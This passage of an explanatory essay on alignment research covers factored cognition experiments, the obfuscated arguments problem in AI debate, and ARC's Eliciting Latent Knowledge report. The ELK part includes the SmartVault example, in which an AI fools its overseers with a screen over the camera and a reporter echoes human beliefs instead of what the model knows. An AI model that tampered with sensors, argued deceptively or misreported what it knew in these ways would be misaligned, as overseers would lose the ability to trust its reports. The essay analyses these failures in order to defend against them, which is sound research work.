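Rejecting every claim would have given an accuracy of about 51%, so the arguments helped. But Ought chose the rules for combining judgments after seeing the data, separately for each depth. With other rules, accuracy at depth 2 fell to 59% or 55%. The results did not show that depth 2 was better than depth 1, although HCH depends on greater depth improving the results. Judges also disagreed widely about the same step.

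Some mistakes came from the splitting itself. One false claim was that a film was about high-school activists. In the supporting quotations, the reviewer called the characters "kids" and "brats", but meant immature adults. A reader of the whole review could tell this from details such as one character's college degree, but those details were so scattered that no short quotation contained enough of them to correct the impression.

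Evans (2020) announced these results on the forum LessWrong in *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments*. Wei Dai, a regular commenter there, later remarked that the experiments did not seem very conclusive and asked why no follow-up had appeared. By October 2020 Ought was building Elicit, a tool to help people make forecasts. Ought's *Judgmental forecasting today* (2020) gives as one reason to automate reasoning that "human work is too expensive", and still lists factored cognition among the unproven approaches. Stuhlmüller later described Elicit as the natural continuation of the human experiments, since language models had become good enough to do the tasks that participants had done. Cost and better models explain the change of direction. The experiments had not shown whether hard questions can be split in this way.

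### Summaries of summaries

OpenAI tested task splitting on book summarization, which people find slow but can still judge. Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, trained versions of GPT-3, a language model that could process only about 2,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) at a time, to summarize books averaging more than 100,000 words. A fixed algorithm cut each book into passages, and the model summarized each one. It then summarized groups of these summaries, and repeated this until one summary of the whole book remained. At every level, the model also received earlier summaries from the same level as context.

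Human labellers wrote example summaries and chose the better of two model outputs. To judge a summary high in the tree, they needed to read only the lower summaries the model had received. Collecting the same feedback from people who had read the entire book would have cost over 50 times as much per example. The model first learned to summarize passages, then trained on those summaries at higher levels.

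For the final test, Wu and colleagues chose 40 popular books published in 2020, after the model's training data ended. Two labellers read each book, wrote their own summaries and rated the others from 1 to 7. Over 5% of the best large model's summaries received a 6 and over 15% a 5, scores that human summaries sometimes received too. But on average the model's summaries were significantly worse than the human ones, and they often read like lists of events.

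Errors grew towards the top of the tree. Ratings for whole books were well below ratings for individual tasks, because a wrong statement in one summary became source material for the next. Each round of training also changed the summaries that reached the higher levels, so the model always worked on inputs somewhat different from those it had trained on. A model trained only on the first passages of each book and one summary above them did about as well as a model trained on the full tree. This suggests that the skill transferred well between levels, but that human feedback near the top did little to repair accumulated mistakes.

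Cutting up the text lost some information, as it did with Ought's film reviews. In *Pride and Prejudice*, a character is asked for her hand in a dance, but the model summarized this as a marriage proposal because the passage it was given did not make the meaning clear. Wu and colleagues also worried about missing a love or resentment that builds up through small details. Each detail is too minor for a chapter summary, so the theme never reaches the final summary, even if every chapter summary is fair.

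Wu and colleagues described their method as a specific form of iterated amplification, with a fixed way of splitting the task and training that starts at the bottom of the tree. The fixed split is a large departure from HCH, where Hugh uses much of his judgment to decide what to ask. The researchers also did not distil the tree into one model that summarises a book directly. The study is still the most informative of these early tests about oversight, because people supervised the task piece by piece and other people who had done the whole task themselves then judged the result.

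### Models that call themselves

Later language models could both split questions and answer the parts in the tree. *Iterated Decomposition* (2023), from Ought, applied this to questions about scientific papers. A developer started with a simple procedure, compared its answers with correct ones, looked for the step that had failed, and split that step further. The developer designed most of the splits, and the model made occasional choices. Most of the improvement came from helping the model use long texts effectively. This is useful, but it addresses a limit on the model's reading more than a human's inability to judge the answer. A person can inspect the steps in this method, which the distilled models in the 2018 experiments did not allow.

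By 2025 researchers were leaving more of the division of problems to the models. Hernández-Gutiérrez and colleagues (2025) introduced Recursive Decomposition with Dependencies, which divides reasoning problems into parts and can be applied to a new type of problem without instructions specific to that type. They presented it as improving performance and execution time while needing less supervision, meaning help such as worked examples for each new task. Its goal differs from that of HCH, whose tree is supposed to preserve the human's decisions about how to divide and combine questions, not reduce the need for them.

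In the same year, Alex Zhang, Tim Kraska and Omar Khattab proposed recursive language models. A long text stays outside the model's context window, the amount it can read at once, and the model writes code to search the text, select passages and give them to further model calls. This closely resembles the pointers in HCH, because the model can pass on material it has not read. In their first experiments, the calls went to an ordinary language model that could not delegate further. They compared cost per query and accuracy on tasks with long texts. Coding and research agents now delegate similarly, giving a subtask to another copy of the same model, which starts with an empty context window.

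These systems show that splitting a task can help a model do more than it could in a single call, which HCH needs. But measuring accuracy and cost does not establish whether the tree preserves a human's judgment. A tree can reach the right answer through steps that no one person would endorse, and many of the questions for which Christiano wanted HCH, such as what a machine should do, have no answer key. A direct test would train models to imitate one person's short answers, build a tree from them, and compare its conclusions with those the person reaches after long, undivided thought. Current systems instead use language models trained on the writing of millions of people and then trained further to produce useful output, so their trees consist of copies of the model rather than of Hugh.

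### When nobody can find the wrong step

Even a capable overseer can fail if a question splits into parts that are easy to check but too numerous to search. Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano called this the obfuscated arguments problem in 2020. It arose in work on debate, in which two AI systems defend opposing answers and a human judges a small part of the argument.

A dishonest debater claims that a number N of about 600 digits is prime, when it is the product of two secret 300-digit primes. It argues that no factor lies in the lower half of the possible range, and none in the upper half. It does not need to know where the mistake is to make this argument. The honest debater can run a quick test which proves that N is not prime, but the test does not reveal a factor, and the judge does not understand it. To refute the argument, the honest debater has to say which half contains the factor,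 then which quarter, and so on for about a thousand halvings, until one candidate remains that the judge can check by division. Knowing the right half each time would amount to factoring N, which is far beyond any known method. If the honest debater guesses, the judge will almost certainly end up checking a number that does not divide N, and the dishonest argument will seem sound.

An unlimited HCH tree would not be fooled, because it could check every candidate, but iterated amplification could be. Suppose the model answers "no" whenever someone asks whether a range contains a factor of N. Hugh asks about the two halves of a range, gets two noes and answers "no" himself, which matches the model's answer. Hugh's own division would contradict the model only on the single candidate that divides N, and training would almost never sample that question out of roughly 10³⁰⁰. The model would therefore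 have almost no measurable loss and satisfy HCH's defining equation on nearly every question, but still be wrong about N.

Ought's experiments had a milder version of this problem. Under one rule for combining judgments, the method accepted nine false claims, and in eight of these cases judges had overlooked missing evidence. People who had read the review could find the gap, and could have pointed it out if they had been given better ways to rebut an argument, whereas no participant can find the flaw in an obfuscated argument.

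The 2025 paper *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* proposes having the opponent estimate how likely each step is to be true, without having to locate the false one. The guarantee holds only if the conclusion does not depend on tiny changes in these estimates. The search for a factor appears to violate this condition, because each candidate's probability of dividing N is too small for any realistic estimate to distinguish from zero. It is unknown how often important questions have this structure, and the answer matters for every method that relies on checking a few branches of a large tree.

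### Properties kept and dropped

Neither teams of people nor trees of model calls can provide identical copies of a person whose judgment an overseer has chosen to trust. Team members exercise human judgment but differ from one another, and the calls in a tree are identical copies of a model.

| Approximation | What it keeps from HCH | What it drops |
|---|---|---|
| Iterated amplification on algorithmic tasks, 2018 | An overseer who splits questions; answers that build on earlier answers | The human; exact imitation; a visible tree after training |
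| Ought's Mosaic trials | Human judgment at most steps; short sessions without the full context | Identical copies; unlimited depth |
| Ought's Relay trials | Human judgment; short sessions | The tree of subquestions; identical copies |
| Ought's judging of answers in pieces | Human judges who see only a small part | Answers produced by the tree itself; identical judges; great depth |
| Book summarization, 2021 | Several levels; text passed upwards; human feedback on the parts | The human's choice of subquestions; humans in the finished system; one person's judgment |
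| Recursive language models | Identical copies of a model; free choice of subquestions; something like pointers | The human; imitation of a particular person; great depth in the first experiments |

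## Eliciting latent knowledge: the predictor, the reporter and the worst-case standard

Christiano came to suspect that some important facts could not be uncovered by any tree of questions. In *My research methodology*, he imagined an AI that learns to predict video by searching through a vast range of possible models of physics and keeping a good one. The chosen model also predicts events off screen, such as which code is running on a computer. But finding it took far more computation than the AI can do while answering a question, and produced too many intermediate results to store. Christiano therefore saw no way to break the search into pieces that an amplified human could follow. Developers must then either rely on predictions they cannot inspect or lose to competitors who use the model.

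Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of getting such a model to report what it knows. The knowledge is latent because the model uses it to make predictions but does not output it. Christiano and colleagues set out the problem in December 2021, in the first technical report of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), and illustrated it with a diamond in a vault.

### A vault that an AI operates

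The SmartVault is a building full of sensors and mechanical devices that can stop even sophisticated robbers. Its owner can watch the diamond through a camera but does not know how to operate all the devices, so an AI operates them. The AI's main component is a predictor, which forecasts future footage from the footage so far and a possible sequence of actions. People rate many of these forecasts, and another model learns to predict their ratings. A search then picks the action sequence whose forecast footage has the best predicted rating.

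People need to understand only the footage, so the vault can use plans that no human could have devised. The danger is that a plan can produce good footage without protecting the diamond. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the best real defence keeps the diamond safe and visible 97% of the time. Another plan puts a picture of the diamond on a screen in front of the camera, so the footage shows a diamond 99.9% of the time, whether or not a thief has been there. If people prefer footage that shows the diamond, the search picks the plan with the screen.

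Christiano and colleagues thought it sensible to install more cameras, which would be harder to fool, but did not want to depend on them. A sufficiently sophisticated plan might defeat them all, and an owner who keeps adding sensors to protect the diamond from the vault's own AI is already in a dangerous position. Sending a person to look inside does not remove the problem, because an inspector is another sensor. In the worst case, the AI incapacitates the inspector and writes the inspection report itself.

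Another way out is to use the information inside the predictor. To forecast the footage correctly after the screen goes up, the predictor must in some way take the screen into account. If the screen will later rip, for instance, an accurate forecast has to include the rip. The predictor's computation therefore contains information about the screen, and people could use it if they could get a truthful answer to the question "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" A "no" would be enough to reject the plan, even if nobody understood how the tampering worked.

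### Reasoning with a Bayes net

A real predictor would be a neural network with internals that are hard to describe. To have something definite to analyse, Christiano and colleagues assumed a predictor that reasons with a Bayes net. This is a diagram of variables, called nodes, with arrows from some nodes to others. An arrow means that the probabilities at the second node depend on the value of the first. Take a small net in which the action a affects whether there is a screen (S) and whether the diamond is in the vault (D), and these two determine the footage (F). The probability of a complete state of affairs is then

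P(S, D, F | a) = P(S | a) × P(D | a) × P(F | S, D).

The predictor fixes the nodes for the earlier footage and the actions, works out probabilities for all the others, and outputs the probabilities for the later footage. Working out the unknown nodes from the known ones is called inference. It can be very hard to go from an observation back to its causes, because that means comparing all the possible explanations. Generating a random example is easy, because one can start at the top and follow the arrows.

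In this simplified case, the people who label the training data also have a Bayes net, with nodes for things they care about, such as the location of the diamond. They see the actions and all the footage, infer the values of their own nodes, and use those values to answer questions.

### Two reporters with the same loss

The reporter is an added part of the network that reads the predictor's internal computation and answers human questions. Developers can train it on scenarios in which the AI running the vault is weak enough that people can tell what happened. This AI may sometimes tamper with the camera, but only in obvious ways.

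The developers hope to get the direct translator, which computes the values of the human's nodes from those of the predictor's nodes. Suppose the predictor has a node for every position in space, recording what is there, while the human has a single node for the diamond's location, with values such as "inside the vault" and "in a robber's pack". The direct translator finds the positions whose nodes record the diamond and checks which of the human's values they match.

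Training could instead produce the human simulator. It takes only the observed and forecast footage and the actions from the predictor, then calculates what a human who saw them would believe. In the invented example below, each reporter answers 1,000 training questions about whether the diamond is in the vault. The loss is the number of answers that differ from the human labels.

| Scenario (invented) | Questions | Human label | Direct translator | Human simulator |
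|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training: nobody enters | 600 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Training: a thief leaves with the diamond in full view | 300 | No | No | No |
| Training: a thief visibly tapes a photo over the lens and takes the diamond | 100 | No | No | No |
| After training: a hidden screen conceals the theft | none | Would be "yes" | No | Yes |

Both reporters have a training loss of 0 / 1,000 = 0. They disagree only about the hidden screen. Suppose that people who see the actions, which look routine, expect the diamond to stay in the vault with probability 0.95. They are sure that the footage will show the diamond if it is there, and think there is a 1% chance of seeing it if it is not. When the footage does show it, Bayes' rule gives

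P(diamond in vault | footage) = 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.05 × 0.01),

or about 99.9%. This is the human simulator's estimate as well. The predictor has traced the effects of the actions and gives the diamond only a 2% chance of being there, which is the figure the direct translator passes on. Developers who screen plans with the human simulator would approve the very plan they built the reporter to catch.

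A single labelling mistake would favour the human simulator, because the simulator would reproduce it. Christiano and colleagues nevertheless assumed perfect labels for most of their analysis. They thought there were plausible ways to make errors rare, and that a strategy that reliably found the direct translator with perfect labels would probably still work with a few errors. The assumption also isolates the harder problem, which is that both reporters fit perfect labels equally well.

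### When the concepts do not line up

ARC described the core difficulty as learning how to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's. A model's ontology is the set of things and categories it contains. The translation above was easy because the diamond's position means nearly the same thing in both ontologies. In an ontology mismatch, the two have no such simple correspondence.

A human might think of solid objects while the predictor represents only atoms. The predictor can also use higher-level concepts than the human does. Christiano and colleagues imagined an AI that makes long-range forecasts from unfamiliar principles about societies, without representing what individual people believe or want. It could still predict what those people say. If asked about one person's wishes, the reporter would have no obvious node to translate, but it could easily say what a human observer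 would conclude.

They were most worried about mismatches too messy to describe as higher or lower levels of detail. They thought large language models contain some structures and computations that people recognize and many that people don't. They called finding the right correspondence "ontology identification" and treated it as one part of ELK. Another part concerns predictors that themselves contain a learning or optimization process, and they had only a rough plan for it.

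Christiano and colleagues restricted themselves to "narrow" ELK, which covers questions that humans already understand and that have a clear answer, so a good translation does not have to explain the AI's concepts to people. Suppose an AI represents a chair as a pattern in constantly changing fields, and someone asks whether it is the same chair as a minute ago. The AI should say yes, because the human idea of a lasting object correctly explains why the chair still looks the same. If someone has secretly swapped the chair for a copy, that explanation is false and the AI should say no.

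Under the same test, a reporter may leave some things out. Suppose Bob, asked for a random number, says "7" because tiny machines have affected one of his neurons. The reporter may attribute this to chance, since people have no better explanation of random choices. But if a machine has replaced the part of Bob's brain that recalls facts and makes him say that Paris is the capital of France, the reporter would be plainly wrong to say that he answered from what he had learned at school.

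### The builder and the breaker

To look for a training strategy, Christiano and colleagues used what is called here the builder-breaker method. One side, the builder, proposes strategies, and the other, the breaker, describes possible cases in which they fail. One person can play both sides. With the SmartVault, the first round goes as follows:

1. The builder proposes a strategy: train the reporter on questions that people can answer with confidence, and hope that it also answers harder ones honestly.
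2. The breaker proposes a test case: the predictor and the human use different Bayes nets.
3. The builder describes the reporter that training should produce in this case, which is the direct translator.
4. The breaker describes a bad reporter that training could produce instead, which is the human simulator.
5. The builder can argue that the breaker's case is implausible, ask for more detail and look for contradictions, or argue that training would find the good reporter after all.

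Whoever loses the argument must try again, the breaker with a new case or the builder with a new strategy, though the builder often gets a chance to revise the desired reporter first. The game can end with a strategy that seems to work on paper and is ready for testing, or with a case that defeats every strategy anyone can think of and weakens the intuition that ELK is possible.

The fifth step can succeed, at least for a while. *My research methodology* describes an earlier failure story in which an AI predicts the world by simulating it in terms of atoms. Christiano realized the story was inconsistent, because the computer running the simulation would have to be part of the simulated world. He then changed the story so that the AI models some things roughly and others in terms more basic or more alien than human ones, which removed the contradiction but brought back the original difficulty.

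The breaker cannot win with just any wrong answer. A winning counterexample has to meet three conditions:

- The model understands the question. It is enough if it can predict how people would answer almost any hypothetical question that clarifies the words.
- The answer is unambiguously wrong, usually about something concrete.
- The model knows that the answer is wrong. The clearest sign is that it correctly predicts an event's observable consequences while denying that the event happened.

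A thief who quickly swaps the diamond for a fake meets the second condition, but someone who replaces its carbon atoms one by one over many years does not, because people could disagree about whether the original diamond is still there. Christiano and colleagues also set aside a reporter that answers correctly until 2022 and then says "banana" to everything, because they expected ordinary training methods to prevent such arbitrary rules. Otherwise they allowed both sides to be vague as long as each side could add detail on request, as mathematicians do when they write informal proofs they expect they could formalize.

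### The case for the worst case

Under these rules, one plausible failure is enough to reject a strategy. Christiano and colleagues set this standard because a method could pass every test on the weak models then available and break down as AI improved, when there might be little time to find a replacement. A strategy that works whatever the model learns would not depend on a forecast of how AI will develop.

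They also expected worst-case work to be faster. Researchers can test many strategies on paper in the time it takes to implement and test one, and they can use very simple cases, because a strategy meant to work in every case must work in those too. Christiano compared this with theoretical computer science, where a researcher looks for an input that makes an algorithm fail. He acknowledged that the two differ in an important way, because a theorist can specify every connection in a network, while nobody can make a story about the world fully precise.

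One objection to the worst-case standard is that it rejects methods that might work. A real network is not a Bayes net, and an imagined failure may never occur. The bar for a failure story is also low. When the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah asked how Christiano decided that a story was compelling enough to abandon an algorithm, Christiano replied that he considered a story plausible until proven implausible. Scott Alexander, who explained the problem to a general audience in *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022), warned that many of the resulting objections to proposed methods would seem "speculative or nitpicky or bizarre".

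Christiano and colleagues replied that a real network would probably reason like a Bayes net at least some of the time. They argued that it would be odd for a strategy to succeed on a complicated predictor but fail on a simple one whose honest answers are obvious. In *My research methodology*, Christiano added that he knew of no proposal that worked because a model was complex. They accepted that messiness could delay a failure. As a crude illustration, a method that works for Bayes nets with up to 10⁹ parameters might work for a messy AI with up to 10¹².

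This is a good argument for starting with simple cases, but it does not fully answer the objection. A thousandfold delay could be very valuable to a developer, especially if the AI systems trained in the meantime could help with safety research, but it counts for nothing under the worst-case standard. A strategy that fails in one strange case also counts the same as one that fails almost every time. Christiano and colleagues did not want practitioners to choose methods this way. If they suddenly had to make a powerful AI safe, they would combine several of the ideas they had rejected. Christiano also wanted experimental work to continue alongside the theory, and expected it to need far more investment eventually.

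### What "knows" means

The worst-case claim is that, for every predictor training could plausibly produce, the reporter never gives an answer A when the predictor unambiguously "knows" that another answer A′ is better. Christiano and colleagues had no formal definition of "knows" and did not expect one until someone had solved the problem.

Christiano and colleagues listed informal signs of knowledge. The question should concern something real, such as the location of the diamond, with observable effects that people roughly understand. Some feature of the model's computation should vary reliably with that location, and this should lower the model's loss. In the vault, the feature could be a group of internal values that changes when the diamond leaves and helps the predictor forecast the footage. They did not claim that knowledge always requires these signs, and they did not know how to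 test for them in an arbitrary situation, so they left the final judgment to a person looking at the particular case.

Christiano and colleagues could reject strategies without settling the borderline cases, because every strategy they considered had a counterexample in which they thought the model plainly knew better. To accept a strategy, someone would have to decide whether the remaining doubtful answers were failures. Similarly, they could describe the direct translator in simple examples, but they had no general rule for which functions should connect the predictor's nodes to the human's, or even a precise reason to expect such functions to exist.

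Even with an exact definition of knowledge, experiments could not prove the worst-case claim, because it covers every case. Researchers could build a small vault, hide a screen in front of the camera and see whether a trained reporter mentions it. If the predictor clearly represented the screen and the reporter still answered wrongly, that would refute the claim, but a right answer would support the strategy only for that predictor and that trick.

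Christiano did not expect a proof of safety either. He hoped, at most, that theory would produce convincing arguments, backed by years of unsuccessful attempts to describe a plausible way for the strategy to fail. Researchers would then have to implement the strategy, measure how much extra computation it needed, and look for failures they had not foreseen.

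## The proposed ELK training strategies and the counterexample to each

The human simulator and the direct translator give the same answers to every question that people can label correctly, so a strategy for ELK has to add something that distinguishes them. Christiano and colleagues proposed eight strategies. Three change the training data so that the human simulator makes mistakes during training. The other five keep the data and add a penalty that should be larger for the human simulator. Each strategy has a counterexample, though Christiano and colleagues considered some counterexamples stronger than others.

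### Labels that an observer would get wrong

In the simplest data strategy, a trusted human operates the vault's devices, tries to fool the observers, and then labels the footage. The operator knows more about the tampering than anyone watching. Suppose the camera has 100 software flaws that a person could think of. The operator thinks of flaws 7, 9 and 42 and exploits 9. An observer thinks of 12, 17 and 90, finds no sign of them and concludes that the camera is fine. An observer who considers three flaws at random will miss the right one 97% of the time, so a reporter that imitates observers would often be wrong in training, while the direct translator would be right whenever the predictor had detected the tampering.

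The counterexample is a more thorough human simulator. People could understand the operator's trick if someone explained it, so a reporter that uses only human concepts could still check for all 100 flaws and find number 9. If the predictor forecast the footage correctly, it had probably identified the flaw, and the reporter could identify it with similar effort. If the predictor missed the flaw, the direct translator would be wrong too. So nothing in the training data favours the direct translator. The two reporters give different answers later, when the AI running the vault exploits something no person knows about, such as an effect in transistors that corrupts the computer's memory under conditions that look harmless.

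People can learn new physics, and AI assistants could help them learn it faster. In the second data strategy, assistants built with methods such as debate and iterated amplification improve the operator's understanding as far as possible. The operator then uses the new knowledge to tamper in ways that the old human concepts do not cover. Christiano and colleagues assumed for the sake of argument that these methods work and that the assistants honestly describe what they find.

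Even so, gradient descent might acquire some knowledge more cheaply than any process people can follow. For example, training a more powerful successor to AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, might cost much less than training a model that can also explain why a protein folds as it does. Suppose the vault's predictor costs $100 million to train, and automating enough science to explain everything it learned costs $5 billion. A competitive method can spend only a little more than $100 million, which would pay for part of that work. A reporter that reasons with the best concepts people could acquire for that sum would answer every training question correctly but miss any tampering that depends on the unexplained knowledge. Christiano and colleagues acknowledged that a builder could defeat this counterexample by showing that groups of people doing science can learn anything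 gradient descent can, but they did not know how to show this.

Imitative generalization, the third data strategy, has people adopt what gradient descent finds. It searches over changes z that people could make to their picture of the world. For each change, a trained model forecasts what a person with AI assistants would predict after adopting it. The search looks for the highest value of

score(z) = log P(z) + log P(x₁ | z) + log P(x₂ | z) + … + log P(xₙ | z).

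P(z) measures how plausible people find the change, and P(xᵢ | z) is the probability they would give to the footage xᵢ after adopting the change. With enough data, better predictions outweigh a low starting plausibility. If people consider one change a million times less plausible than another, but each of 1,000 videos is 2% more probable under it, the videos favour it by a factor of 1.02¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 400 million, so it scores higher overall.

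The best change might therefore discard the concepts "diamond" and "robber", or it might keep the words and alter their meaning, which is worse if nobody notices. People who adopted the change could predict the footage very well but would not know how to label anything else. Christiano and colleagues compared this to receiving the code for a simulation of our universe from the aliens who run it. Civilization might have needed tens of thousands of years to discover the simulation's rules, but people with the code might work out in a few years which parts correspond to everyday objects, and the right answer might be obvious once they saw it. However, the researchers wanted a procedure for recognizing the right correspondence in any model, and they did not have one. People now faced the same problem as the trained reporter, which was how to translate from an unfamiliar model.

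### Penalties on the reporter

After these failures, ARC suspected that better data alone could not solve ELK. Alignment Research Center's *Prizes for ELK proposals*, which announced a contest for new strategies, advised entrants to "open up the black box" and include a term in the loss for the model's structure. The total loss is then

L + λR,

where L measures wrong answers, R is the penalty and λ sets its weight. With perfect labels, L is zero for both reporters, so training should prefer the one with the smaller R. A larger λ cannot change which one that is.

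A penalty on complexity seems promising because the human simulator has to contain a whole model of how people think, while the direct translator needs only to locate human concepts in the predictor. But the human simulator does not grow with the predictor, and the translator may. Suppose the simulator takes 10 million parameters to describe. The translator takes 1 million, plus one for every 1,000 nodes in the predictor's Bayes net. For a predictor with N nodes, the preference flips when

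1,000,000 + N / 1,000 = 10,000,000, which gives N = 9 billion.

| Nodes in the predictor (invented) | Translator's parameters | Simulator's parameters | Preferred reporter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 2 million | 10 million | Direct translator |
| 9 billion | 10 million | 10 million | Neither |
| 100 billion | 101 million | 10 million | Human simulator |

Training a separate reporter for each kind of question postpones the point at which the translator becomes more complex than the simulator. A translator that answers only questions about diamonds might need 10,000 parameters, plus one for every 100,000 nodes, while the simulator still needs the whole human model to answer well. That point then comes at about a trillion nodes.

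To make the growth plausible, Christiano and colleagues used Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die according to fixed rules. The people in their example see only how many cells are alive in each 1,000-by-1,000 block. They think in terms of objects, such as a thing of size 5 that moves diagonally, while the predictor tracks every cell. The translator has to store the exact pattern of cells that makes up each object, so its description grows in proportion to the size of the pattern. The simulator needs only the rules for how objects behave, which the researchers expected to grow more slowly. If an object has m cells, and the translator's description has length m and the simulator's 20√m, the translator is shorter below 400 cells and longer above. This shows that the simulator could become the shorter of the two, but not that it would in a real network, and the researchers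 conceded that layers of physics could not make translation more complex forever.

Penalizing computation time is more likely to favor the translator. To answer a single question, the human simulator has to infer what a person would believe about the whole scene, whereas the translator can look up a result the predictor has already computed. The lookup could still be slow if the predictor is very large. If the predictor has 10¹³ nodes and the answer depends on many of them, the simulator may be faster. But the simulator's work could also grow as the predictor improves, because the simulator makes the best inferences it can, while the translator can reuse the predictor's inferences.

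Training therefore selects the human simulator only if the training questions require fairly easy inference. Exact inference is impossible in general because some scenes contain things like encrypted messages, but the translator might not be able to decrypt those either, in which case they would give it no advantage. Christiano and colleagues wrote that this counterexample offered "much more hope" than the earlier ones, and they could not rule out a clever dataset on which translation would be the faster way to answer.

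Another penalty relies on the order of the predictor's computation. The predictor computes its forecast of the footage last, or furthest "downstream", and the human simulator needs that forecast. The penalty counts all the computation behind the values a reporter reads, plus the reporter's own. Suppose a thief takes the diamond at step 50 of the predictor's computation, and a screen hiding the theft rips at step 90, shortly before the footage ends at step 100. After step 50, the translator can report that the diamond is gone. The simulator has to continue until it can determine whether a person watching would see the rip.

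In the counterexample, a more careful thief rigs the camera at step 10 so that it will always show the diamond, and will later steal the diamond only if nobody can find out. From step 10, people are certain to believe the diamond is safe, even though it may still be stolen. A reporter can therefore answer "yes" at step 10, forty steps before the translator, if it stops as soon as it can show either that the diamond is safe or that people will think so. If this shortcut ever saves time on the training data without causing an error, training could favour it.

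The direct translator is like a dictionary for one particular predictor. It might test whether node 38 equals node 187, which would be meaningless in another network. The human simulator reads only the footage and the actions, so it works with any predictor that represents these in the same way. A penalty could therefore grow with the number of predictors that a reporter suits. Counting them is impractical, so the proposed algorithm trains an alternative predictor that is as simple as possible while still making the reporter's answers look plausible to people. If P is the complexity of the real predictor, A that of the alternative and C that of the reporter, the penalty is roughly

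R = P − A + C.

A translator fits few predictors, so the alternative predictor has to be nearly as complex as the real one, and P − A is small. A bad reporter can get the same benefit by memorizing the real predictor and giving nonsense answers whenever it detects a different one. Memorizing the predictor adds a lot of complexity to the reporter if the predictor is complex, but little if it is simple.

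| Reporter (invented numbers) | Complex predictor, P = 100 | Simple predictor, P = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Direct translator, C = 30 | 100 − 75 + 30 = 55 | 8 − 8 + 30 = 30 |
| Human simulator, C = 10 | 100 − 5 + 10 = 105 | 8 − 1 + 10 = 17 |
| Human simulator that has memorized the predictor, C = 10 + P | 100 − 100 + 110 = 110 | 8 − 8 + 18 = 18 |

Since A lies between 0 and P, the translator's penalty is never below its own complexity, and the plain simulator's is never above P + C. The simulator therefore has the lower penalty whenever the translator is more complex than the simulator and predictor combined. This could happen if the predictor applies a few short physical laws to very many atoms. But such a predictor would also need a long description of the world's starting state, including what people are like. Christiano and colleagues doubted that this added complexity would save the strategy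 but considered the question unsettled. They also thought that the reporter would typically be much less complex than the predictor, in which case the penalty has "significant promise".

Finally, a developer could compare a reporter's answers about different situations. Suppose a vault normally has a 1% chance of stopping a thief and a 1% chance of tampering with the sensors to hide the theft. Some actions have a property, X, that looks harmless but helps with tampering. Given X, the predictor assigns a 49% chance to tampering, while people still estimate 1%. The predictor therefore assigns about a 50% chance to the diamond looking safe.

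The human simulator has access to that forecast but explains it in human terms. When the diamond looks safe, it assigns about equal probability to a successful defence and to tampering, so each gets about 25% over all cases with X. It almost never reports both, since either one explains the footage. If the two were independent, they would occur together about 6% of the time. The direct translator reports 49% for tampering, 1% for a successful defence and about 0.5% for both, which is what independence implies. A penalty on suspicious correlations like the simulator's would favour the translator.

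A bad reporter could learn to pass the test by identifying which correlations would look suspicious and adjusting its answers in the opposite direction. This requires information about where people's expectations are wrong, and getting it from the predictor takes a lot of computation. But a smaller model might be enough. If the predictor is 10¹² times as large as the human's model, a reporter could run an intermediate model twice the size of the human's a million times with 1/500,000 of the computation needed to run the predictor once.

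Christiano and colleagues described their argument against consistency checks as "very far from watertight". They compared the checks to a result in complexity theory: an examiner with little computing power can verify many more claims by questioning two provers who cannot communicate than by questioning one. This is because each prover has to stick to a common story without knowing which questions the other received. Consistency checks might similarly make honesty the easiest strategy if the reporter cannot predict which other situations the developer will ask about.

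### What an engineer could have coded

The report's appendices give the five penalties as short functions in a programming notation. The predictor is a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses what it expects into a list of numbers, z, and reconstructs the footage from them. A reporter reads z, a human asks a question and assigns a loss to the answer, and the program adds 0.1 times the penalty to that loss. The complexity penalty is the sum of the squares of the reporter's weights. The time penalty is measured with a clock, though a real system would infer the time from the network's architecture. For the penalty on downstream values, the reporter receives the random numbers from which z is generated, so it has to spend time recomputing any later values.

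This code illustrates the ideas and would not run as printed. In the Game of Life example, for instance, the function for human inference loads the predictor's starting probabilities instead of the human's. In the autoencoder, the part that should revise z after seeing the outcome has no effect on how well the program reconstructs the footage, so training would make it ignore the outcome. A programmer could fix such slips quickly. Supplying the functions that stand for people, who have to ask good questions and recognize implausible answers, would be much harder.

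| Strategy | Could an engineer have coded it in 2022? | What was missing for the full strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Labels from the operator | Yes, in a small simulated vault | Operators who know tricks that no human understands |
| AI-assisted science | Only parts of it | Assistants that can do research and report it honestly at low cost |
| Imitative generalization | Perhaps for very small problems | A usable way to write down large changes to human knowledge and forecast their effects |
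| Penalty on complexity | Yes, with a standard penalty on weights | A measure that favours translation however large the predictor is |
| Penalty on computation time | Yes, with a network that can stop early | Questions that are hard for the simulator but easy for the translator |
| Penalty on downstream values | Yes, with the same kind of network | A way to prevent early guesses about what people will believe |
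| Penalty on working with many predictors | A rough version, by training a second predictor alongside the first | A reliable test of whether a reporter suits a predictor |
| Penalty on inconsistency | Yes, for checks chosen by hand | Checks that a bad reporter cannot pass cheaply |

Christiano and colleagues reported no trial of any of the eight strategies. They wrote that even some of the simplest approaches had not been thoroughly explored and would probably play a role in a practical attempt. The middle column shows that the worst-case standard was a bigger obstacle than a lack of software. In 2022, an engineer could have trained a reporter with a penalty on its weights, but a good result would not have shown whether the strategy would work with a larger predictor.

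If they had to make a powerful AI safe at short notice, the researchers would train many reporters with different data, architectures and combinations of penalties, and reject a plan if any reporter detected tampering. If each of ten reporters had an independent 20% chance of being a direct translator, the chance that at least one was would be 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. Real reporters could easily fail together, which would make the chance much lower. The rule also increases false alarms. If each of the ten reporters independently rejects 1% of good plans, the group rejects nearly 10%. A warning from a single reporter is useful evidence only if nobody has trained the reporters to raise alarms or to disagree for the sake of disagreeing.

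Christiano and colleagues would have different people label the data with as much AI assistance as possible, and would include some extremely careful data and deliberately tricky scenes. To deal with labelling errors, they suggested a loss that punishes an answer only if it is clearly worse than an alternative, so that arbitrary differences in wording do not count. AI critics could also point out how a labeller might be mistaken, and people could skip the question if they were no longer confident. With a billion labels, the error rate might have to fall below one in a billion, which is too demanding to achieve by checking every label by hand. Developers could instead look for the few labels that most influence the reporter's behaviour, then recheck or discard them.

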